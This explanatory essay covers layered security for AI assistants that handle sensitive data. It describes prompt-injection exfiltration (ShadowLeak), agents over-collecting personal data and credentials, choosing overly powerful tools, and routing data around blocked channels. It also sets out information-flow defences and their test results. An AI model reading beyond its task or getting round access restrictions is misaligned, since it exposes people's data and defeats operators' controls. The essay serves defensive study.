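# Defence in depth for AI systems that handle sensitive data: why monitoring complements access controls

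## What is defence in depth, and how do AI systems come to handle sensitive data?

Defence in depth means protecting something with several different safeguards, so that the failure of one does not leave it unprotected. Soldiers, reactor engineers and computer security specialists have all used the term. The idea now applies to AI systems that read patient notes, customer records, email or source code for the organisations that run them. The two main safeguards for these systems are access controls, which set in advance what data a system may reach, and monitoring, which records what the system does and checks the record for wrongful actions.

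### From battlefields to reactors to computers

Defence in depth was originally a military term with a slightly different meaning. An army that defends in depth deliberately gives up ground. Its commanders expect the attacker to break through the first line, and they count on the advance slowing and spreading out until they can counter-attack. Engineers also expect the first line to fail sometimes, but they don't give up ground deliberately, because losing sensitive data such as patient records is not an acceptable way to gain time.

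Defence in depth entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). Early versions had three levels of protection, which had grown to five by the time of the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuller account, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The first level is good design and construction, which keep the plant running normally. If that fails, the second level, surveillance and control systems, detects the fault and returns the plant to normal operation. The third level is safety systems for the accidents that the designers foresaw, the fourth is procedures for managing severe accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant.

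The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably outside its normal state, which makes departures from that state easier to prevent than to manage. Operators may not run a plant with one level missing just because other levels remain. The levels also have to be independent, because a fire or flood can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. In a later publication on small reactors, the IAEA again calls for independent levels, and for better mitigation as well as better prevention.

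By 2000 the American military was applying the term to its computer networks. In a February 2000 brochure, the US Joint Staff compared a well-defended network to a medieval castle with ditches, rings of walls and towers. The castle also had sentries, and people inside the walls watched one another for suspicious behaviour. The Joint Staff warned that repeating the same method at successive barriers may fail against an attacker with a variety of methods.

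The National Security Agency's undated paper *Defense in Depth* explicitly pairs prevention with monitoring. Even the best security products have weaknesses, so an adversary will find a usable one sooner or later. The agency therefore recommends placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each with both "protection" and "detection" measures. Against insiders, it lists physical and personnel security as the first line of defence, and access controls together with audit as the second. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary entry *defense-in-depth* that the strategy integrates people and operations with technology, which matters for monitoring because an alert does little good unless someone is responsible for responding to it.

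### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

Security engineers often sort safeguards by when they act. A preventive control stops an action before it happens. For example, a hospital's record system refuses to let a receptionist open a psychiatric file because her role does not include access to such files. A detective control reveals an action during or after it, as when an audit log keeps a lasting record of who accessed what, when and why, and an alert fires if one account opens four hundred files in a night. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, as when an administrator locks that account and restores the records its user altered.

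*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* makes nearly the same distinctions, which it calls authorization, auditing and recovery. It defines auditing as recording who did what to whom and later examining the records. Organisations can easily skip the examination. If they do, they will detect nothing from the log, though it may still help with repairs.

The categories can overlap in one piece of software. A program that reads outgoing email and holds suspicious messages until a person approves them both detects and prevents. The important distinction for the defender is whether a check happens before or after the harm.

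### What Saltzer and Schroeder asked of a protection system

Much of the vocabulary of access control goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a secure system has to prevent *all* unauthorised use, and that to prove it does, a designer would have to show that she had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody at the time knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws, so the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious.

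Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that it makes suspected misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need to be audited. Tight permissions therefore make monitoring less work, which is one reason to think the two are complements rather than alternatives.

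Complete mediation means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Its designers should also be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed since then.

The paper also explains why failures of prevention can stay hidden. If a system denies access by default and grants it by explicit rule, a mistake in a rule tends to lock out somebody who should get in, and people notice that quickly. If the system instead allows access by default and lists exclusions, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and normal use may never reveal it.

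Compromise recording comes from the analysis of physical security, and Saltzer and Schroeder left it out of their eight design principles because it applies only imperfectly to computers. It suggests that a mechanism that reliably records breaches could replace more elaborate ones that prevent loss. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. Similarly, an army that knows its tactical plan has leaked can draw up another. The closest equivalent in a computer was a record of when each file was last used. If that record was tamperproof and reported to the file's owner, it might help to expose unauthorised use.

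They had a serious reservation. Computer systems rarely took this approach, they wrote, because "it is difficult to guarantee discovery once security is broken". Copying a file causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo any traces, including the system's own records of tampering.

They were criticising recording used in place of prevention, so their argument applies less directly to monitoring used alongside it today. Better engineering can also reduce the risk of erased traces, for example by keeping the log on a separate machine that the intruder cannot alter. But it cannot remove the limit shown by the example of the tactical plan. Recording was good enough there because the army could replace the plan. A patient cannot replace their medical history, and even a perfect log of its disclosure would not make it secret again.

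### Anderson's case for watching authorised users

Five years later, James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) presented a different argument for recording, one that did not depend on anyone breaking in. The paper studied how to improve auditing on a client's computers. The client already collected audit data every day as a by-product of accounting and turned it into weekly or monthly reports. Most of these reports went to data-processing staff, and the users and sponsors of the databases mostly did not see them.

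James P. Anderson Co. argued that better access controls do not make audit trails less necessary. On a machine without access controls, the audit trail has to reveal unauthorised access. Once controls are in place, it still records failed attempts, and it becomes virtually the only way to detect actions that are "authorized but excessive". A permission check does not refuse a request that falls within the rules, so it gives no warning.

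The report distinguishes insiders by how hard they are to find:

- A *masquerader* works under somebody else's name and password. To the computer he is the legitimate user, but his activity comes on top of the real user's, so it should show up as use at odd hours, or as an abnormal frequency, volume or pattern of access.
- A *legitimate user* who misuses his own access may leave no such extra activity. Large transfers of data should stand out, as should reading that his job does not normally call for. Small misuse will not: the report concedes that no satisfactory statistical method is likely to catch someone who extracts two extra records.
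- A *clandestine user* has seized control of the machine itself and can suppress the audit records. The report's remedy is to keep independent trails for each major component, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them. It admits that this also makes more work for whoever has to read the trails.

All of this assumes that an analyst can establish "normal" ranges for each user from past records. If someone normally works at any hour of any day, the analyst has no usual working time to compare against. Still, the basic argument lasted. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) described auditing as the last line of defence because no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. She also noted that the vast amount of audit data was a practical obstacle that called for automated tools.

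### How an AI system reaches data

In Anderson's scheme, an AI system that handles sensitive data is usually a legitimate user, because its operators have given it access to the data it needs for its work. The language model itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. Ordinary software around the model fetches and sends the data, and most of the useful places for a control are in that software.

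Sensitive data can reach a model through retrieval from a document store. The software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the text that the model receives. The software can check permissions during this search if the index records who may read each passage. If the builders indexed every document under one account with broad access and did not carry the permissions over, the search will return the most relevant passages to any user, whether or not that user may read them.

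Another route is the tool call, a request by the model to run a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model produces the function's name and its inputs, such as a recipient and a message. The surrounding software can refuse the request or run it, and it returns the result to the model as more text. An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. It makes many tool calls, and each result affects the next request, so its operators cannot list in advance every record it will access.

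Each search or tool call reaches the data under some identity. The software may present a delegated credential, a token that a member of staff grants so that it can act for her with some or all of her permissions. It may instead use its own account, which needs wide access if it has to serve everybody. Both are forms of AI-mediated access, which is access to data by an AI system on behalf of a person or organisation. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that an agent never have the same identity as its user. The operator should be able to tell whether the user acted, the agent acted on its own behalf, or the agent acted for the user.

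This is a vendor's design advice, offered without measurements. But it follows fairly directly from the 1975 principles, because nobody can limit an agent to the permissions it needs, or trace a request to it, without distinguishing it from the people it works for. Microsoft also places the most emphasis on the application around the model. Training can make a model's behaviour safer but can't guarantee it, whereas ordinary code can enforce the same rule every time.

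Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

One traditional argument for monitoring is that it deters misuse. *Defense in Depth* counts the added risk to the adversary as a benefit of detection, and people who fear discovery may hold back. It is far from clear whether AI agents would do the same, so it seems safer to justify monitoring them by what it finds and how soon.

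### A clinic's assistant

A clinic might have an AI assistant that can search patient notes, answer staff questions and send email. A nurse asks it to summarise a patient's last three visits and send the summary to the patient's family doctor. The request passes through four steps, and both kinds of control can apply at each.

| Step | What happens | Possible preventive control | Possible detective control |
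|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The nurse signs in and types her request | Login, and a check that her role includes use of the assistant | A log of who asked for what, with an alert for use at unusual hours |
| Search | The software searches the notes and returns passages | A filter that limits the search to patients in the nurse's care | A log of every note returned, with an alert for unusual numbers |
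| Reading and drafting | The model receives the passages and writes a summary | Removal of details that the task does not need | A scan of the passages for text that resembles instructions |
| Output | The model requests an email, and the software sends it | A list of permitted recipients, or approval by the nurse | A comparison of the patients named in the email with the patient in the request |

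Suppose a faulty search filter also returns the notes of another patient with the same surname. The permission check has failed without any visible sign. A log of the returned notes would contain two patient numbers, although the nurse asked about one person. A reviewer or a program needs the request and the search results in the same record to notice the mismatch.

Timing matters more at the output step. If the clinic compares names before the software sends the email, it can hold the message back. If it compares them the next morning, a stranger's medical details are already in a doctor's inbox, and the clinic can only tell the patient and ask the doctor to delete the message.

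The identity the assistant uses affects every row. If it opens notes under a single account for the whole clinic, the notes system's log may show only that the assistant read three hundred records in one day. From that, a reviewer couldn't tell whether forty members of staff had asked ordinary questions or one of them had been looking up their neighbours.

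## Why do permissions not settle what an AI system may do with data?

A permission check compares a request with a rule. When the clinic's assistant asks for a patient's notes, the software looks up whether the assistant's account may read them. The check usually doesn't cover who prompted the request, whether the task needs the whole file, what the assistant has already read, or where the text will go next. An assistant can therefore disclose data wrongly without breaking any rule its operator wrote. The check is also only as reliable as the code that implements it. Tighter permissions would help much more with some kinds of failure than with others.

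### A trusted program working for the wrong person

A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to use that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

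A customer then named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Every check in this story followed its rule, and Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen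 "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from the security company Semgrep, applies the same analysis to AI agents. Agents seem easier to confuse than the compiler was. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model has no such separation, which makes prompt injection possible.

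ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, is an example. The security company Radware (2025) showed that an outsider could send a user an email that made the agent pass on personal data from the mailbox when it read the email during an ordinary task. The user did not have to open the message. Nobody had given the outsider any permissions, but the agent had permission to read the mailbox because the user had connected it, and it could contact websites because research requires that.

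The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* reported that the customer's own security tools did not detect the leak, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and the data bypassed the customer's firewalls and the security software on its computers. Radware, which sells security products, called such leaks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. It was describing its own demonstration, not a theft from a real customer, but OpenAI acknowledged the flaw. Radware reported it on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August and confirmed the fix on 3 September.

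Tighter permissions could have stopped ShadowLeak, because an agent that reads mail but cannot contact arbitrary websites cannot send the mail out by that route. But people want a research agent to use their mail and the web in the same task, and each permission is reasonable by itself. Capabilities would help only if software outside the model kept track of whose request each action served. That is close to information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules on where it may go. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formalised this connection in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

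ShadowLeak doesn't show that any monitoring would have done better, either. A customer monitoring only its own network would have missed the transfer, because the useful evidence was on OpenAI's side.

### More access than the task needs

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two incidents that NordLayer, a security vendor, says it found with its monitoring product AI Scout. In one, which involved no attacker, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access token, and the project's instructions specified which configuration file held it. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

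In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to the external AI service that ran the model. Later, while working on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, the settings that programs on the machine share, which exposed more passwords. The assistant eventually acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

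This account comes from a vendor whose own product caught the incident, so we can't use it to estimate how common such incidents are. But the mechanism is ordinary, since the permission covered a whole file when the task needed only one line of it.

Controlled tests suggest that agents often take more data than they need. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 tasks with synthetic records and no attacker. Before testing, they defined the minimum data for each task, counting an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. In cases that tested which fields an agent would request from a record, the agent could use the same tool to request named fields or all of them, and the researchers checked that the narrower request was enough. An agent failed a case if its tools returned personal data beyond the minimum, such as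 a patient's full record when the task called for two laboratory values.

All ten agents collected unnecessary data, in between 6.77% and 51.95% of cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but agents with similar completion rates could differ widely. GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of the tasks and over-collected in 20.56% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86.46% and over-collected in 51.95%. Protective instructions in the prompt prevented only a small part of the over-collection. Newer models have since been released, and these percentages may not hold for them.

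The AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea tested a broader set of mistakes, including disclosure to the wrong people. Their study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), ran three agents through twelve routine office tasks, again without attackers. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute. In one task, the agents had to turn entries from a vulnerability database into security issues and a summary report. They met at least 97% of the criteria for correct work, but only 10% of runs met every criterion for handling the data safely. A language model graded the runs, and the two institutes got different scores on the same scenarios, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between completing the work and handling the data safely.

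An agent may also choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that many mainstream models did so in simulations where a weaker tool was enough, sometimes after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. Additional training significantly reduced this behaviour. NordLayer's coding assistant did something similar when it could not find its file.

Tighter permissions would do more to prevent this failure than any other in this section. If the engineer's company had kept the token in a separate vault and given the assistant access to nothing else, the assistant could not have read the other passwords. An operator could likewise remove the option to request all fields. But permissions are usually set for an account and last for months, while an assistant may need particular data only for a task that takes a minute. A clinic's assistant may need two fields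 for one question and twenty for another. Its operator would have to know in advance what each task requires and set permissions for each one separately.

Permissions also have to cover every route to the data. In NordLayer's other incident, a company's official connection between an AI assistant and its internal documentation appeared to block some pages. An employee asked whether a separate access token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee may only have wanted convenience. Tightening the official connection would not have helped while the token still worked.

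Sometimes the other route is outside the organisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes findings by Glow, another security firm. Coding agents were trying to show reviewers pictures of their changes, but the code-hosting service would not display images from private projects in the way the agents needed. The agents put the images in public projects instead. In 93% of cases those projects were under the developer's own username, so a rule on the company's account would probably have missed most of them.

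### Two permitted averages and one salary

Suppose an organisation lets its staff ask an AI assistant for average salaries but never for an individual's. It also forbids averages over fewer than ten people. A manager and the eleven other members of her team have an average salary of 52,000, and the average for the other eleven is 50,000. The assistant is allowed to give out both figures.

The twelve salaries add up to 12 × 52,000 = 624,000. The eleven add up to 11 × 50,000 = 550,000. The manager therefore earns 74,000. In general, if $A$ is the average over $n$ people and $B$ is the average over the same people without one of them, that person's salary is

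$$x = nA - (n-1)B.$$

The minimum group size makes no difference, because the subtraction works for a group of any size. Rounding gives little protection unless the group is large. If the assistant rounds each average to the nearest 100, each may be off by 50, and the calculated salary may be off by as much as 12 × 50 + 11 × 50 = 1,150. Anyone who does the calculation still learns that the manager earns between 72,850 and 75,150. With a thousand people, the possible error would be almost 100,000, which would hide the salary.

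This can happen without anyone intending it. An assistant that reports a team's average pay every month will reveal a salary if one person leaves between two reports and nothing else changes. An AI agent writing a report on pay might also run both queries because comparing pay with and without management is sensible.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, helps explain why ordinary permissions miss this. Access control models specify who may see which rows, columns and documents. The older protections the survey reviews suit stored data and one-off releases, whereas an agent queries live data over many steps. The manager's salary does not appear in either answer, so a check that looks at one answer at a time would not block either of them.

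An agent can also infer one kind of fact from another. One group of tasks in *PrivacyPeek* tests whether an agent retrieves data that its task doesn't require and that could support a sensitive conclusion, such as a list of purchases suggesting that a customer is pregnant. A narrower permission would help in that case, because the agent didn't need the list.

It would not help with the salaries unless the organisation stopped giving out averages, or refused the second query because of the first. To refuse the second query, the organisation would need a record of what the person has already learned, and ideally of what colleagues could tell them. The preventive control would then depend on the same kind of history that monitoring keeps. A reviewer would need that history too, because each logged query looks harmless on its own.

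### A rule that stops working without a sign

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can use a user's emails and documents to answer questions. An organisation can label emails confidential and set a data loss prevention rule to stop Copilot from using them. In early 2026 the rule failed, and Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails anyway. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Microsoft confirmed the fault.

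Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reported that a code error was the cause. The error affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that inboxes were not affected, but sent replies often include the message being answered.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an article by a Microsoft 365 administrator whose own organisation was affected. The administrator did not notice the problem at first. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, according to *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*.

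Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objected that this misses the purpose of the labels. If Microsoft is right, the failure was much less serious than a theft, because no stranger read anyone's mail. But the rule was meant to limit what the assistant could process, and it failed for those two folders. A law firm that had promised a client to keep letters away from AI tools would have broken that promise even if the only person who read them was the lawyer who wrote them.

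Tighter permissions would not have fixed this fault. The rule already prohibited what happened, and the same faulty code might well have failed to enforce a stricter one. The organisation could have blocked Copilot from all email, but then it could not have used Copilot for ordinary messages.

The fault was also hard to see from outside because its only symptom was a useful summary. Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected this of a control that wrongly lets something through.

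A simple test can reveal such a failure. The administrator's article describes sending an email labelled confidential about an invented project, then asking Copilot about the project. When the rule was working, Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. An organisation that ran this test every morning would have had a good chance of noticing the fault in January. Microsoft has since announced a standard message for users when a rule keeps content from Copilot. This makes a working rule easier to recognise, but somebody still has to notice when an expected message is missing.

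Retrieval systems can fail just as quietly when the search index does not carry over each document's permissions. CrowdStrike's *Data Leakage*, a security vendor's article, warns that this happens often, though it gives no figures.

### Emergencies that nobody can list in advance

If a hospital lets doctors open only their own patients' records, the doctor on duty can't open the record of an unconscious patient he has never treated. Many hospitals therefore let staff override the restriction, a practice called *break the glass* after the covers on fire alarms. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

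This arrangement deliberately replaces some prevention with monitoring. Hospitals accept it, according to the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), because care is often unpredictable and fits strict rules poorly, and because the need for information comes before privacy in a crisis.

Staff may use the override when there is no emergency. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic records and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives second-hand figures from a study in Norway, where staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through an override and about 45% of users had used one. If those figures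 are even roughly right, the override had become a normal way to open a record.

In the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied, the log was too large for anyone to audit effectively for misuse. A snooping employee's override would have been one entry among a great many legitimate ones. The log was still useful, because the reasons staff gave for their overrides showed where the ordinary rules did not fit the work and how to improve them.

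Wrongful access can go on for years before a hospital discovers it. *7 hospitals whose employees wrongfully viewed patient records*, from Becker's Hospital Review, includes a Hawaii Pacific Health employee who looked at records inappropriately from November 2014 to January 2020. The case does not specifically involve the override, but it is a reason not to assume that a later review will be prompt. In Sweden, care providers must systematically review their access logs, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from IMY, the country's data protection authority. This legal duty at least makes it harder for providers to consult the log only after a complaint.

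Tighter permissions would make this problem worse. Staff would either override them more often, making suspicious cases harder to find in the log, or go without information they needed to treat a patient. Permissions that fit the work better would reduce routine overrides and make the remaining ones easier to review. The thesis recommends basing access on the actual process of care, so that a patient's transfer to another ward, for example, could open the record to the staff there. Some emergencies would still fall outside any rule, so the hospital would still need the override and somebody to check its use.

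The scope of an override matters more when an AI assistant can use it. A doctor who uses a break-glass override herself opens one patient's record and reads what she has time to read. If the assistant inherits her override as a general permission, it could search thousands of records before anyone reviews its access to the first. It seems safer to have the doctor give the reason for the override herself, and to limit the assistant's extra access to the named patient and a short period. The log should also show that the assistant read the records and whose override it used.

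## How far can stronger prevention go?

An ordinary permission check has no further effect once an assistant has read a record, but information-flow control still applies. Software outside the model labels the data, works out labels for whatever the model produces from it, and checks those labels before the assistant acts. This is probably the strongest argument for relying on prevention, because it stopped every attack in several tests. It also made agents less useful, and the tests assumed somebody had labelled the data correctly.

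### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data a confidentiality label and an integrity label. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written or altered it.

When a model summarises several documents, nobody can reliably tell which document influenced which sentence, so the software assumes that each one influenced everything. The summary is untrusted if any of its sources is. Its permitted readers are the people who may read every source:

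$$R = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Before the assistant sends a message, the software checks the recipients $Q$ against this list and allows the message only if every recipient is on it ($Q \subseteq R$).

Suppose the nurse at the clinic asks the software to email a summary of a patient's last three visits to the patient's family doctor, Dr Lund. All three visit notes list the nurse and Dr Lund as readers, so the summary does too, and the software sends it.

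Now suppose the search filter fails and also returns a note about another patient with the same surname, whose doctor is Dr Moen. The permitted readers of the summary become

$$\{\text{nurse}, \text{Lund}\} \cap \{\text{nurse}, \text{Moen}\} = \{\text{nurse}\}.$$

Dr Lund is no longer on the list, so the software blocks the email. The search still went wrong, but the other patient's details stay inside the clinic. The software would block the email even if the summary never mentioned the other patient, because it cannot detect whether the summary does.

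Checking the readers doesn't prevent prompt injection. A letter from outside the clinic might contain text that makes the assistant email Dr Lund when nobody asked it to, and that email would pass the check. Costa and colleagues therefore add a rule that the software allows a consequential action, such as sending a message or making a payment, only if the decision to take it rested entirely on trusted data. But patients' notes often include letters from outside. An ordinary assistant that had read one couldn't then send any email, so the nurse's harmless request would fail too.

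### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
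3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

For the nurse's request, the plan would be to fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, look up the family doctor in the clinic's directory and send the doctor the summary. Text hidden in a letter could spoil the summary but couldn't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the letter.

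The tags matter because a correct plan can still use a wrong value. If the plan took the doctor's address from the notes instead of the directory, a forged letter could supply a different address. A policy could then block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

This separation rules out some tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the privileged model can't write the plan, because it can't read the email.

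Researchers have often tested these systems on AgentDojo, which simulates tasks in an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack, and plants malicious instructions in some of the material. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Banking is a hard case because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The drop may be smaller on other tasks, but completion rates are hard to compare without knowing whether the policy checks were on.

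CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the nurse's approval before any email. To make this possible, it simplifies the loops in a plan, so it may reject some safe plans.

### FIDES: hiding what the planner need not see

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a single planning model that works step by step. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the contents directly, but the software then treats its decisions as untrusted and blocks most consequential actions.

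Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. Attacks on an agent without checks succeeded 152 times. With FIDES's checks on, three attacks succeeded under AgentDojo's scoring, but the researchers reclassified all three after inspecting them, which left none.

An ordinary agent with the same kind of checks also allowed no attacks, while FIDES without checks allowed 21. The checks therefore provided the guarantee, and the main benefit of hiding data was that the checks blocked less useful work. The share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows both effects:

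| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A better model recovered some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the banking failures were by design. Genuine and forged bills both contain payment instructions, and a rule based on origin can't distinguish them if both come from outside.

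The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear test of the mechanism, but it guaranteed that the labels would match the attacks. A clinic can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

### Recovering the lost work

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. They say that in practice an ordinary agent asks a person to approve every consequential action, so its high completion rate depends on a lot of human attention. They measured what share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, 59.1%.

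Prudentia takes the labels and rules into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This reduces interruptions but makes a mistake more harmful, because the software then treats everything in the email as trusted.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results. When APPA refuses an action, it tells the agent what would make the action acceptable, such as a manager's approval for that exact request. The agent can also read untrusted material in a temporary branch that returns only values in a fixed format, like a ticket number and a severity level. The researchers tested three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 24 tasks from an existing benchmark and 20 corporate scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected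 runs, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt.

In the corporate scenarios, APPA only slightly reduced the amount of useful work agents completed. Agents completed 88% to 90% of the scenarios under its policies, compared with 90% to 92.5% under deliberately open policies, which let 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeed. However, the 1,320 runs reuse 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

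Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out, partly because frontier models now resist its planted instructions without any defence. The drop from 152 successful attacks to none with FIDES therefore probably overstates how much its checks would add against the same attacks today. This may not hold for attackers who adapt to the newer models.

### AGATE: checking authority and origin

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that fits around existing agents without changes to their code. Before an agent acts, the gate checks whether somebody authorised the action and where the data in it came from. It makes both decisions using fixed rules, without a language model.

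AGATE accepts authority only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the surrounding software recorded. In one test, a planted file claimed that the user had approved all future refunds. When the operator had declared no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund because the file's claim did not count as an approval. A recorded approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

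AGATE tracks the origin of data differently from CaMeL and FIDES. It stores fragments of what the agent has read and looks for them in what the agent tries to send, rather than carrying labels through the model, so it can miss data that the model has reworded. In a test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE refused a request, the agent rewrote it, and a later request to permanently delete messages went through. AGATE also blocked legitimate work. It refused at least one request in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent was properly reusing text it had read.

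The evaluation included 153 records of attack sequences and 252 monitored runs on 63 scenarios, but it did not report the overall rate of successful attacks with the gate on or the rate of tasks that failed because of it. The researchers also compared twelve business scenarios on two platforms. The tool call they were looking for appeared in all twelve on the platform where AGATE could only record actions, and in two on the platform where it could block them. The platforms differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking. AGATE is a plausible design, but these results are not enough to rank it against FIDES.

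### Simpler restrictions

An operator can get some of this protection without labels. The ShadowLeak attack worked because one agent could read private mail, process text from strangers and contact outside websites. If an agent lacks any one of these abilities, a planted instruction can't complete the theft through that agent alone. The clinic could let its assistant read the notes and draft the summary, but have the nurse send it.

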